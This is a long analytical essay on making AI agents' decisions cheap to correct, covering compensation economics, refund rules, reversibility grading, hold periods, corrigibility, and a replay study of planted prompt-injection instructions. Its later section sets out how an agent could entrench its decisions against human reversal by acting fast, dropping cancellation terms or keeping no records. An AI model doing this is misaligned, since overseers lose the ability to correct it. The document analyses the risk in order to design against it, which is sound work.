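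It is unclear how *Quoine* would apply to today's AI agents. B2C2's software was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so the court could ask why its programmer had chosen that output. A language model may offer a price that nobody chose. The majority also took into account what the person running the software learned before the contract was made, which suggests looking at what the company that deployed the agent knew. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

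### How compensation affects reliance

A compensation rule also affects what people do before anything goes wrong, because someone who expects repayment risks less by relying heavily on a decision. Shavell (1980), in *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract*, treated damages as a substitute for a contract that covers every possible event, which would be too costly or impossible to write. Ideally, damages lead people to behave roughly as that contract would have required. Shavell showed that full compensation doesn't achieve this because it encourages too much reliance.

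Suppose the city approves the nursery, and there is a 20% chance that a planner will reverse the approval. Before the operator knows whether that will happen, she spends *R* thousand euros on fitting out the warehouse. If the approval stands, the fittings bring in 20√*R* thousand euros. If it doesn't, they are worthless. The expected gain, counting the operator and the city together, is

0.8 × 20√*R* − *R* = 16√*R* − *R*.

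This is greatest when *R* is 64. The fittings then bring in 160 if the approval stands, or 128 on average, so the expected gain is 64.

If the city promises to repay everything she has spent, a reversal costs her nothing. Her own expected gain is

0.8 × (20√*R* − *R*),

which is greatest when *R* is 100. Raising her spending from 64 to 100 costs 36 and brings in another 32 on average, so the extra spending is wasteful. But the operator bears its cost only if the approval stands, which makes it 28.8 on average to her, and the city pays the other 7.2. The total expected gain falls from 64 to 60. Replacing her lost income instead of her spending would have the same effect, since she would receive 20√*R* whatever happened and would again choose 100.

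A fixed payment of 64 corrects this. The operator gets 64 after a reversal however much she has spent, so spending more doesn't increase her compensation, and she chooses 64 again. But someone who had spent almost nothing would also get 64. The city can avoid this by repaying what the operator spent, up to 64, which gives her the same reason to stop at 64.

To set the right limit, the city would need to know how profitable the nursery is and how likely a reversal is. It will rarely know either exactly, but the error often matters little. In this example, the loss from full repayment is 100 times the square of the chance of reversal:

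| Chance of reversal | Best spending | Spending with full repayment | Expected gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.25 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 64 | 100 | 4 |
| 50% | 25 | 100 | 25 |

Full repayment therefore does little harm when decisions are seldom reversed, but it wipes out the entire expected gain when the chance of reversal is 50%. Germany's cap on compensation for permits would not help here, because the approval is worth at least as much to the operator as she spends.

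If the city pays nothing, the operator also chooses 64, because she bears the whole loss herself. But refusing compensation makes her more careful only if she knows about the 20% risk. If she thinks the approval is final, she will spend 100 and may lose it all. Pintarich's bank presumably lent on a similar assumption.

### The decider's incentive to avoid mistakes

The city can also influence the chance of reversal. Suppose a second check of the map costs 10 and reduces the chance from 20% to 5%. If the operator adjusts her spending, the expected gain rises from 64 to about 90, so the check is well worth its cost. But if the city owes nothing after a reversal, it saves nothing by checking. Even if it owes a fixed 64 after each reversal, the check saves it only 9.6 on average, slightly less than the 10 it spends.

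The size of a fixed payment doesn't change how much the operator spends, so the city could promise her 160, the income she loses if she has spent 64. The check would then save the city 24 on average, and the city would have good reason to pay for it. But a payment of 160 might attract people who don't intend to open a nursery and hope the city will reverse their approval. It may be better for the city to pay the full 160 but give the operator only what she spent, up to 64, and put the rest into a fund for other claims.

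These calculations assume that the city responds to costs as a business would. But taxpayers pay for the mistake, and the official who could have checked the map may never notice the bill. An official who does notice will be more tempted to let a known error stand if the bill is large.

### Kaplow's case against compensation

Louis Kaplow argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that governments should generally not compensate people for losses from legal change. If a competitor's invention makes a factory obsolete, the state doesn't compensate the owner. Kaplow thought a loss caused by a new law was basically similar. Firms that expect compensation will build factories without considering that the law may change, just as the nursery operator spends too much when the city promises to repay her. He preferred to leave the risk to private insurance and diversified investment,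 which can spread losses without removing the reason to plan for them.

Kaplow's argument is much stronger for changes in general policy than for the reversal of one mistaken decision. An investor can often anticipate a new pollution law and can own shares in many companies. The operator has one nursery, and the risk comes from an error that the city could have prevented and she could not have detected. An insurer would struggle to price a policy against misread maps without knowing how often the city's agent misreads them. If cities published their agents' error rates, operators could insure themselves more easily, and the argument would be more persuasive in these cases too.

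Some relying parties can protect themselves against a reversal better than others. A firm like B2C2 can estimate the risk that an exchange will cancel a trade, limit its exposure and spread its business over several exchanges. Pintarich, who had one tax debt and relied on one letter, could not spread the risk in this way.

### Rollbacks for AI agents

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose "rollbacks", systems for voiding or undoing an AI agent's actions. A user could request a rollback if an agent malfunctioned or an attacker took control of it. Two users could also let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

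When someone reverses a purchase and gets a refund, the merchant who relied on the purchase has to return the money. Chan and colleagues expect resistance from businesses that would have to undo transactions. Merchants cannot easily predict demand if they don't know how many orders will be undone, and somebody has to review the requests to undo them. If the benefits are large enough, governments could encourage businesses to allow reversals. The researchers compare this to US legislation that lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

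Chan and colleagues also warn of moral hazard, where people take less care when someone else pays for their mistakes. If rollbacks were easy to get, developers would have less reason to build good oversight into their agents, and users less reason to watch them. The cost would shift to whoever operated the rollback system. Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollbacks only to users who pay towards them through insurance premiums, deductibles or co-payments.

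Suppose an agent orders a €500 printer when its user wanted a €50 ink cartridge, and the merchant spends €30 on delivery and restocking. A free refund leaves the merchant with the whole €30 loss. A €30 deductible would make the user more careful, but it would reduce the merchant's resistance to refunds only if the merchant received the money. Insurance premiums based on an agent's record would also put pressure on its developer, because users would avoid agents that were expensive to insure.

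Chan and colleagues leave open how people might abuse rollbacks and whether access to them should depend on an agent's reliability. One abuse would be to order a suit, wear it to a wedding and then claim the agent ordered it by mistake. They do not estimate how much rollbacks would cost merchants, so it is hard to judge how large the deductibles would have to be.

### Refunds for agents' purchases in late 2026

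Payment companies have begun to write rules for agents' mistakes, but the rules leave large gaps. Much of the available information comes from firms that sell help with payment disputes, which have a reason to present the risk as large. One of them, Chargeflow, reports that as of November 2026 no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK was written for purchases by agents. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would be the first.

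General consumer law still helps in some cases. EU consumers usually have 14 days to return goods they bought online, without giving a reason, so the user in the example could probably send the printer back. Exceptions include custom-made goods and hotel rooms for specific dates. The US has no equivalent general right. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card, but a use counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Someone who gave an agent their card and told it to shop probably can't rely on this protection if the agent merely bought the wrong thing.

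According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability*, Visa's rules of October 2026 make cardholders responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider but contain no procedure for disputing an agent's purchases. If a cardholder disputes one anyway, the ordinary rules for online payments apply. The merchant pays unless it wins the dispute or has used a form of authentication that moves fraud losses to the cardholder's bank. No rule requires the company that runs the agent to pay.

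A cardholder may not be able to describe the problem correctly. Banks sort disputes by standard reason codes, and TinyFish's *Who Pays to Unwind It* points out that none covers an agent that misunderstood what its user wanted. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports a similar complaint from Chargebacks911, another company in the dispute business. The existing system assumes that a human decided to buy and assigns liability based on what that person chose to do.

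American Express has gone further than Visa. It has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers. Chargeflow says this protects cardholders, but that American Express has not stated how it will treat merchants. The user with the unwanted printer would get the €500 back, but the merchant might still bear the €30 cost.

Users whose agents trade or send money can lose far more. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, and warns that users are responsible for such mistakes.

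The company that builds an agent can usually do the most to stop it from misunderstanding its users, but it is the only party that the card rules don't require to pay. The American Express promise may change this indirectly, because a network that pays for agents' mistakes has a reason to refuse to register agents that make too many.

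## What should an agent do to keep late correction cheap?

When a reversal causes only small losses, it matters less who bears them. The size of the losses depends largely on what the agent does before anyone notices the mistake, because the agent chooses what to commit to, when, and whom to tell.

Suppose a housing association lets an AI agent hire builders. The agent compares quotes for a new roof and confirms the job with one builder. The next day a manager finds that the winning quote left out the scaffolding, and gives the job to another firm. By then the first builder has ordered tiles cut to size and turned down another customer. The loss would have been smaller if the agent had waited a day before confirming, or had asked the manager why the winning quote was so low.

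### Grading actions by how far they can be undone

Before acting, an agent can work out how much of the action someone could later undo. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes. Reading the quotes changes nothing outside the agent. Entering the job in the association's own calendar is reversible, because deleting the entry restores the calendar exactly. Confirming the job is compensable if the association can cancel for a fee. A settled payment is irreversible.

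One paper concludes that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Better planning cannot make it easier to undo what the agent has already done. Correction is easier if the agent uses tools that allow reversal, such as a booking service that accepts cancellations, or leaves the irreversible step until last. The paper's proof mostly spells out its definitions, but the advice is sound.

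They also tested a way of handling changes of mind, using simulated tools. In each run, the user gave new instructions partway through that conflicted with a compensable step. One method undid everything and started again, while theirs went back only as far as the earliest conflicting step. A language model rated the results about equally good (3.17 and 3.07 out of 5), but restarting threw away 14.6 times as many completed steps. The changes arrived while the agent was still working, so the test doesn't cover cases where someone has already acted on the decision, such as a builder who has bought the tiles.

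Zhai and colleagues also rate each task by the share of its available tools that are harmless or fully reversible. This rating can mislead because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with nine harmless tools and one that sends payments scores 90%, even if it uses the payment tool constantly.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns the grade into a score between 0 and 1. For each kind of work, a person lists which tools undo which. An action with an exact inverse can score 1, one that takes a fee to reverse scores less, and one that uses something up or affects outsiders scores 0. A series of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses anything below 0.80. Fees can therefore add up without lowering the score. Three bookings that each score 0.855 also score 0.855 together, although cancelling them would cost three fees.

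These results are a reason to avoid strict vetoes. Kang and colleagues ran six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, and POLAR raised the average score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, but most did worse on retail tasks, where POLAR often blocked customers' requests to return or exchange goods. A return is a late reversal, so a rule against irreversible actions can also prevent corrections. In one airline test, a version that refused almost every change gained as much as the full system, so the grading may have added nothing there.

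### Five classes and their permissions

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | What the agent's side can recover | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act | Read the quotes |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Edit a private cost sheet after saving the old version |
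| R2, compensable | An acceptable equivalent, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Book a builder who charges a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | The earlier state, but only with outside help or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Remove a contractor's access to the building |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing that matters | Never act without explicit permission | Send one builder's quote to a rival |

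An action counts as R1 only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the person or organisation the agent works for can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Because of the last condition, the grade depends on reliance and can get worse after the action. If the agent puts the wrong date for the roof work on the tenants' web page, the mistake is restorable until a tenant reads it.

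Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol. They put 333 in R0, the grade for tools that change nothing, and 115 of the other 203 in R4.

They then replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, to see when a guard based on these classes would have asked a human for approval. In 949 runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of them, and the researchers could tie 29 of those successes to a particular action. The guard would have asked before all 29 actions, while a simple rule that separates reading from writing would have asked before 18. In the other 1,209 runs, which had no attack, the guard would have asked 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule.

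All 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. An agent can pass on private data in the address it requests. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18, the same as the simple rule. The replay is therefore good evidence for watching web requests but weak evidence for having five classes. The nine extra approvals are a small increase, but both rules would interrupt a person about 1.6 times per harmless task. Someone asked for approval that often may stop reading the requests, as pharmacists did with cancellation messages.

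The grades are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and rated 148 of them. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. The draft had put 31 of the sampled tools in R1, where an agent may change things without asking, but Sufi put only two there. These differences suggest that two careful people could give the same agent very different permissions, but they don't measure agreement between independent raters, because the only reviewer was a co-author who saw the AI's suggestions.

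One difficulty is deciding what counts as telling someone. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, e-mailing the builder is R4, because the builder can't unlearn the message. Booking through a website that notifies the builder automatically might count as R2, even though the builder learns the same thing and orders the same tiles. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

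The grade also depends on whose losses the agent counts. If the association can cancel the roof job for €100, confirming it looks compensable to the association. But the builder, who has turned down another customer, may lose €3,000. An agent that counts only its own side's losses will grade such an action as cheap to reverse because somebody else pays.

### Choosing the action that is easier to reverse

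If two actions are equally good, the agent should choose the one that is easier to undo. For example, it can save a notice as a draft before publishing it, or reserve a builder's time before signing a contract. The reversible option usually takes more time or money, so the agent has to decide whether being able to undo the action is worth the extra.

Suppose a hotel charges €600 for a room with free cancellation and €540 for one without. If *q* is the chance that a manager will cancel the trip in time for a refund, the company expects to pay €600(1 − *q*) for the flexible room and €540 for the other. The flexible room is cheaper on average when *q* is more than 10%. An agent whose managers cancel one trip in fifty should normally take the €540 room, unless the trip is unusually likely to be cancelled.

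Free cancellation can also move the loss to somebody else. A large hotel can spread the cost of cancelled rooms over thousands of guests, but a builder who keeps a week free for a customer who then cancels may earn nothing that week. A flexible contract with a small firm should therefore include a fair cancellation fee.

### Saving the earlier state

Before changing a record, the agent should save the old version and check that it can restore that version. Waghmare and Sufi would let a saved copy move a change from its original, stricter class to R1 only if the system has confirmed the copy before the change goes ahead.

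Restoring a saved copy can also do damage. In experiments, an agent edited a file, somebody else then added to a different paragraph, and the researchers undid the agent's edit. Restoring the whole saved file erased the other person's work every time. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit, as long as the two changes didn't overlap. When they did overlap, the safe procedure was to leave the file alone and ask a person.

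Databases had the same problem. An agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and deleting the table also deleted the row. Comparing the database with its original state would have shown a perfect recovery. The agent should therefore save both the earlier state and a description of its own change, so that a later correction can remove only that change.

Saved copies may not spare people many approvals. In the replay, treating saved files as restorable removed one approval request across the 1,209 harmless runs and 14 across the runs with planted instructions. All 29 harmful actions would still have needed approval.

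### How long to hold a decision

Once a builder has bought tiles, restoring a saved copy doesn't undo the purchase. A hold period can help by giving people time to find a mistake before the builder hears of the decision, but it also delays every correct decision.

A simple model illustrates the trade-off. Let *p* be the probability that the decision is wrong. People take 1/*λ* hours on average to discover an error, and the chance that they discover it in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has gone unnoticed. Once the builder hears of the decision, the loss from reversing it grows by *r* euros an hour. Each hour of delay in telling the builder costs *d* euros.

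If the agent holds the decision for *h* hours, the chance that an existing error is still undiscovered at the end is exp(−*λh*), which means *e* to the power −*λh*. From then on, people take another 1/*λ* hours on average to find it, during which the builder's loss reaches *r*/*λ* on average. The expected cost of the whole arrangement is

*C*(*h*) = *dh* + (*pr*/*λ*) exp(−*λh*).

Holding for a little longer costs *d* per hour and saves *pr* exp(−*λh*) per hour. The agent should release the decision when the two are equal, which gives

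*h** = (1/*λ*) ln(*pr*/*d*).

If *pr* is no greater than *d*, even the first hour of holding the decision loses at least as much as it saves, so the agent should not hold it at all.

For the roof, suppose 2% of awards are wrong, people take 10 hours on average to find an error (*λ* = 0.1), the builder's loss grows by €500 an hour, and delay costs €2 an hour. The first hour of holding saves about €10 and costs €2. After 16 hours, people have found four out of five errors, and another hour would save only the €2 it costs. The hold costs €32 and the remaining errors cost an average of €20 per award, for a total of €52, compared with €100 if the agent confirms the job at once.

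The agent can instead make the decision provisional, telling the builder immediately but adding that the association may still reverse the award until a stated time. If this leads the builder to take on costs half as fast, *r* falls to 250 and the expected cost is €50 with no delay. Adding a nine-hour hold lowers it to €38.

These figures are only an illustration, and the model assumes that losses grow steadily from zero. In practice the first step is often the expensive one. The builder may turn down another job on hearing the news, and lose €5,000 whether the reversal comes an hour later or a week later. With a fixed loss *F* at first reliance,

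*C*(*h*) = *dh* + *p*(*F* + *r*/*λ*) exp(−*λh*) and *h** = (1/*λ*) ln(*p*(*r* + *λF*)/*d*).

The fixed loss has the same effect on the hold as an extra *λF* of hourly growth, here €500.

| What the agent does | Expected cost, no fixed loss | Expected cost, €5,000 fixed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms at once | €100 | €200 |
| Holds for the best time | €52 (16 hours) | €66 (23 hours) |
| Confirms provisionally at once | €50 | €150 |
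| Holds, then confirms provisionally | €38 (9 hours) | €60 (20 hours) |

The table assumes that a provisional label halves the hourly growth but does not prevent the fixed loss. Under that assumption, the label helps much less than a hold, because the builder turns down the other job with or without the label. If the builder keeps the other customer waiting because of the label, it could prevent the fixed loss too.

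### When the hold is worth nothing

The model's most doubtful assumption is that people find errors as quickly during the hold as they do afterwards. Many mistakes are found only because somebody acts on them. For example, the builder arrives and asks where the scaffolding is, so the manager looks at the quote again. If people find errors only a fifth as fast during the hold, its first hour saves €2 and costs €2, so there is no reason to hold the decision at all.

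An agent should therefore have the decision checked during the hold, because simply leaving it in a queue overnight achieves much less. If a reviewer finds errors three times as fast as people otherwise would, the best hold falls to nine hours and the expected cost falls to €25, excluding the reviewer's pay.

Discovering an error may also take far longer than 10 hours. If it takes 1,000 hours on average, or about six weeks, the same formula gives a holding period of 67 days. No tenant with a leaking roof would accept that, and the model's cost of €2 per hour is too low for such a long delay. When errors surface slowly, the association should pay for a better check at the start.

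The chance of discovering an error may also change over time. Doctors who open the wrong patient's record often notice within minutes, so a short hold catches many of their errors and a longer one adds little. Losses can depend on the time of day too. If the tile supplier starts cutting at 17:00, a check that finishes at 16:30 is far more useful than one that finishes at 17:30, so the agent should plan around 17:00 rather than an average.

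### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should develop a natural area that it can't restore afterwards. They showed that the prospect of better information is a reason to hold back, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

Suppose developing a valley now brings in 10 a year for two years, or 20 in total. Left alone, the valley is worth 6 this year and either 2 or 20 next year, with equal chances, and everyone will know which by next year. Promising today to preserve it for both years is worth 6 + 11 = 17 on average, so development seems better.

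But the society can also leave the valley alone for a year and then decide. It gets 6 in the first year, then 10 from development if the valley turns out to be worth 2, or 20 from preservation if it turns out to be worth 20. The average total is 21, which is more than it gets from developing now and 4 more than it gets from a fixed promise to preserve the valley. Economists call that extra 4, the value of being able to choose after learning more, option value or quasi-option value.

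A hold period also has option value. The housing association gives up €2 an hour to keep its choice of builder open while somebody checks the quotes. This is useful only if the information arrives in time and somebody is free to act on it. If the manager never reads the quotes, the hold period adds delay and has no option value.

Waiting can also be irreversible. If the builder's offer expires at noon, an agent that waits may lose it, and if rain is coming through the roof, the damage grows in the meantime. An agent should therefore compare what it would lose by acting with what it would lose by waiting.

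### Do provisional decisions help people who need certainty?

Pintarich's bank would probably not have lent against a letter marked provisional. People who borrow, move house or hire staff because of a decision need to be able to rely on it, and they can't if the office calls every decision provisional.

The objection is right about one cost that the hold model leaves out. The €50 figure for a provisional award holds only if the builder loses nothing by being careful. If the builder's caution delays the work, the tenants bear that delay in the 98% of cases where the award was correct. Suppose that caution costs €1 an hour, half as much as a full delay, for as long as the provisional label lasts. The best label then lasts 16 hours and the expected cost is €76, compared with €52 for a plain hold. Partial reliance can be worse than a hold because it leaves some of the loss and some of the delay.

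Still, a label doesn't take away certainty the decider never had. Pintarich's letter gave his bank a false assurance. With an honest letter, he might not have got the loan, but he would have known in December that he needed a ruling on the interest first.

An agent can give people more certainty while still leaving room to correct errors. It can make part of the decision final, as the tax office could have done by fixing the amount of tax and leaving only the interest open. It should also state in the notice when provisional status ends and what happens then if nobody acts. If a decision is marked "provisional until Friday at noon, then final", a bank can lend on Friday afternoon, but it may never be able to lend if the decision is marked only "subject to change".

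People who need an answer quickly should also be able to ask for an early check. In the roof example, a builder who loses €10 or more for each hour of delay should get no hold, because *pr* is only €10. A fixed 16-hour wait would delay that builder as long as someone who doesn't mind waiting until next week.

Where an error would cost only money, the organisation can go further and promise to honour the decision even if it turns out to be wrong. The relying party can then be certain that the decision will stand, and the organisation has a reason to check it beforehand. But if a city has approved a nursery on contaminated land, it has to be able to reverse the approval whatever it has promised, so the most it can offer is a promise of compensation.

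Labelling every e-mail from the association provisional would undo most of these gains. Builders would either ignore the warning or raise their prices to cover the risk. If they raised their prices, the association would pay for uncertainty even on jobs it has checked. German law avoids the same danger by limiting reserved rights of revocation.

### Committing in stages

An agent can often let the useful, harmless part of the work begin instead of putting all of it on hold. For the roof, it could hire the builder to do a survey first and confirm the main job later.

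Suppose the builder's loss grows by no more than €50 an hour during the survey phase, and delay costs only €1 an hour because some of the work is under way. The best survey phase then lasts 22 hours, and the expected cost is €42, which is €10 less than with a complete hold. The saving depends on a first stage that moves the project forward a good deal but commits the builder to very little, so it would be useless to have the builder order all the tiles in that stage.

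An agent that makes the same decision for many people can start with a small group. If it has ten thousand letters to send from one template, it can send a hundred and wait for replies before sending the rest. A faulty template then misleads a hundred people instead of ten thousand. This works if the fault affects everyone and the first recipients are likely to notice it. A fault that affects only one letter in five thousand probably won't appear in the first hundred.

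The order of the stages also matters. Zhai and colleagues recommend leaving irreversible steps until late, when the user has had more chances to object. For a trip, the agent can reserve a refundable room and get the dates approved before buying a nonrefundable flight. This delay can cost money, because the fare may rise in the meantime.

### Recording who knows

When the agent releases a decision, it should record whom it told, what it told them and how to reach them. The association's dependency records won't include the builder's order for tiles, because the builder places it without the association. But the agent can at least record that the builder knows about the decision, and ask when the first unrecoverable expense will fall due.

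The answer is useful before any reversal. If the builder replies that the supplier starts cutting the tiles on Thursday, the manager knows to check the award by Wednesday, before correcting it becomes expensive. The agent could also ask the builder to send a message before placing the order. That message would give the association a last chance to correct the award, and would give the builder some protection if the association didn't respond.

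The record also shows whether an action is still restorable (R1) in Waghmare and Sufi's sense. A mistaken price in an internal file is restorable while nobody outside has seen it. Once the agent has sent the file to three builders, restoring the old version corrects only the association's copy. The list of recipients is then more useful than the backup, because it shows who else needs the correction.

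Telling fewer people also makes a decision easier to reverse. If only the builder needs to know today, the agent can wait until the award is final before telling the tenants, who might otherwise take a day off work for nothing.

### Reporting doubts early

An agent often has evidence that a decision may be wrong, such as a quote far below the others. If it reports the evidence when it decides, the association can hold the doubtful decisions and release the rest.

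This could cut the expected cost in the hold model by about half. Suppose 90% of awards have a 0.4% chance of being wrong and the other 10% have a 16.4% chance, which gives the average error rate of 2%. An agent that can tell the two groups apart should release the safe awards at once, at an expected cost of €20 each, and hold the doubtful ones for 37 hours, at an expected cost of €94 each. The average is €27 per award, compared with €52 for a uniform hold.

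Marking doubtful awards helps only if the agent's doubts are informative. An agent that marks half its awards as doubtful to protect itself will delay good decisions and lead the manager to ignore the marks. The association can check this by comparing the awards the agent marked with those that managers later reversed.

Who hears about the doubt also matters. A manager who learns that the quote may have left out the scaffolding can check it and find the error sooner, which raises *λ*. A builder who learns the same thing can wait before ordering tiles, which lowers *r*. Telling both is best when there is a specific problem. A vague warning mostly just worries the builder, who can't see the other quotes.

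Doubts that arise after release are more urgent, because each hour adds to the loss. If an error would cost €500 an hour and an agent comes to think there is a 50% chance of one, it should tell someone before spending six hours making certain. Waiting those six hours has an expected cost of €1,500, while asking the builder to pause until the afternoon might cost a few euros.

### What developers ask of their models

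OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's rules for model behaviour on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), under the new version, models should limit harm by staying within fixed safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of their actions. A builder's order for tiles is a foreseeable consequence of confirming a job, so this principle should cover outsiders who rely on an agent's decision.

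Earlier guidance addressed the practical steps more directly. OpenAI (2025) wanted its models to identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. It also listed "controlling side effects" and expressing uncertainty as ways to limit the damage from mistakes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* described agents that fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the older guidance probably still reflects what OpenAI intends.

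In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith put particular weight on human correction because training is imperfect and people need to be able to find and correct a model's faults before they spread. If Anthropic genuinely asks Claude to pause or stop, Claude should comply and express any disagreement openly, without working against the request. They reason that stopping, which they call the "null action", is rarely harmful. Claude should also consider the interests of people it isn't working for, which would include the builder.

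Stopping can do more harm once others have relied on the agent. The purchasing agent's reservation of twenty freezers would become a sale at midnight unless someone released it. An agent can obey a stop order at once and still hand over a list of its open commitments, with when each one becomes expensive and whom to call. The manager then decides whether to release the reservation or let the sale go through.

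## Could an agent gain by making its decisions costly to revoke?

An agent makes its decisions easier to correct when it delays them, carries them out in stages and records them. If it instead acts immediately, all at once and without records, more of its decisions may be left in place, because a human who finds a mistake will also consider how difficult or disruptive it would be to reverse.

### The thirtieth supplier

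Suppose a city's AI agent chooses a new format for electronic invoices, and every supplier has to adapt its software. The format has a fault that will cost the city €10,000 in extra work over the next few years. Dropping it would cost €1,000 for choosing another format, plus €300 for each supplier that has already adapted. Let *H* be the remaining harm, *k*₀ the fixed cost of reversal, *k* the cost per relying party and *n* the number of relying parties. A human who compares costs will reverse the decision only if

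*H* > *k*₀ + *kn*.

Before any supplier adapts, reversal would save the city a net €9,000, and each supplier that adapts reduces that saving by €300. Reversal is just worth doing when 29 suppliers have adapted, because it costs €9,700, but with 30 it costs €10,000, which is as much as it saves.

Suppose the city scores the agent by the share of its decisions that are not reversed. The agent makes 1,000 decisions like this one, 20 of them are wrong, and a reviewer finds all 20. If each decision has five relying parties by then, reversing an error costs €2,500, so the reviewer reverses all 20. The agent scores 98%, and its errors cost €50,000. If each decision has thirty relying parties, the reviewer leaves the errors in place, which raises the agent's score to 100% and the cost of its errors to €200,000.

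An agent can gain by hurrying all its decisions, even if it doesn't know which are wrong. If it did know, it would gain most by hurrying the doubtful ones, which are the ones it should delay.

The agent could also raise the cost per party, *k*, for example by signing contracts without cancellation terms. If *k* doubles to €600, reversal stops being worthwhile at 15 suppliers. Keeping no dependency records has a similar effect. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent has to store the links needed for a rollback at the time it acts.

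Reliance doesn't protect every mistake from reversal. If the fault also cost each supplier €400, every new supplier would add more to the harm than to the cost of reversal, strengthening the case for reversal. That is why the number of people Robodebt wrongly charged was a reason to end it. A mistake is easier to entrench when it harms one group and a different group relies on it.

The human may also have a less disruptive option than full reversal. If most of the harm comes from future suppliers, the city can reverse the decision only for them, giving them a better format while the existing thirty keep the old one. That wouldn't help with a nursery on contaminated land.

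Humans can play this game too, and the deliberately missed deadline that worried the court in *Alcan* would be an example.

### Entrenchment without intent

An agent can reach the thirtieth supplier before review simply because it works fast. Suppose people take 10 hours on average to find an error, with the same constant chance of discovery as in the hold-period model. How often they find it in time then depends on how fast suppliers adapt.

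| Suppliers added per hour | Time until the thirtieth | Chance that someone finds the error first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 hours | 95% |
| 3 | 10 hours | 63% |
| 30 | 1 hour | 10% |
| 600 | 3 minutes | 0.5% |

At 600 an hour, people would have to find errors within a minute on average to restore the 95% chance. Real suppliers adapt more slowly than that, but other software agents might not.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a similar problem with whole technologies. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the invoice example, the city learns about *H* while *n* is growing. Collingridge was describing changes that take years, but a fast agent could go from the early stage to the late one in an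 afternoon. An agent may also influence both parts of the problem, since it decides whom to tell and supplies much of what the reviewer knows.

Many people's separate choices can produce the same result. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts an older economic formula for technological lock-in. A person's payoff from delegating to AI is

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, *n* is the number of people who delegate, and *r* is what each person gains when one more joins. Quality falls as *n* rises, because unchecked errors spread and people lose the skill to judge results. Suppose each new user lowers *P*/*C* by 0.2 and adds 0.3 through *r*. After thirty have joined, quality for effort has dropped by 6, but everyone's payoff has risen by 3, so nobody has a reason to leave.

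Informal ways of coordinating can also become entrenched once enough agents follow them, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists among the hazards of agents that work across organisations. A human who wanted to change such a practice might find no single decision to reverse.

People may come to rely on the agent itself as well as on its decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organisation can keep the legal authority and technical means to switch off an AI system but lack a workable alternative to it. It recommends independent fallback systems, people who keep the relevant skills, and rehearsed transitions, all of which lower *k*₀ in the model.

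### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Alignment researchers have mostly studied agents that might resist being switched off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the term "corrigibility" its technical meaning in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible agent must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new agents it builds.

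The invoice agent could meet all these conditions, since its programmers could alter it or switch it off at any time, and still reach thirty suppliers before the review. The definition is broad enough to include help with reversing past decisions, but the mathematics concerns a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues ask, but don't answer, what an agent should do if it has begun constructing a building when someone presses the button. Dismantling the building might require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

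Their main proposal is utility indifference, which adjusts the agent's score so that it has nothing to gain by preventing the button from being pressed. To apply it here, replace the button with a reversal. Let *U*ₙ be the agent's score if the decision stands, *U*ₛ its score if a human reverses it, and *a* what the agent does beforehand. After a reversal, the agent receives *U*ₛ plus a correction:

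*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | stands, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | reversed, *a*],

where E means the expected value. The agent then expects the same score whether or not the human reverses the decision.

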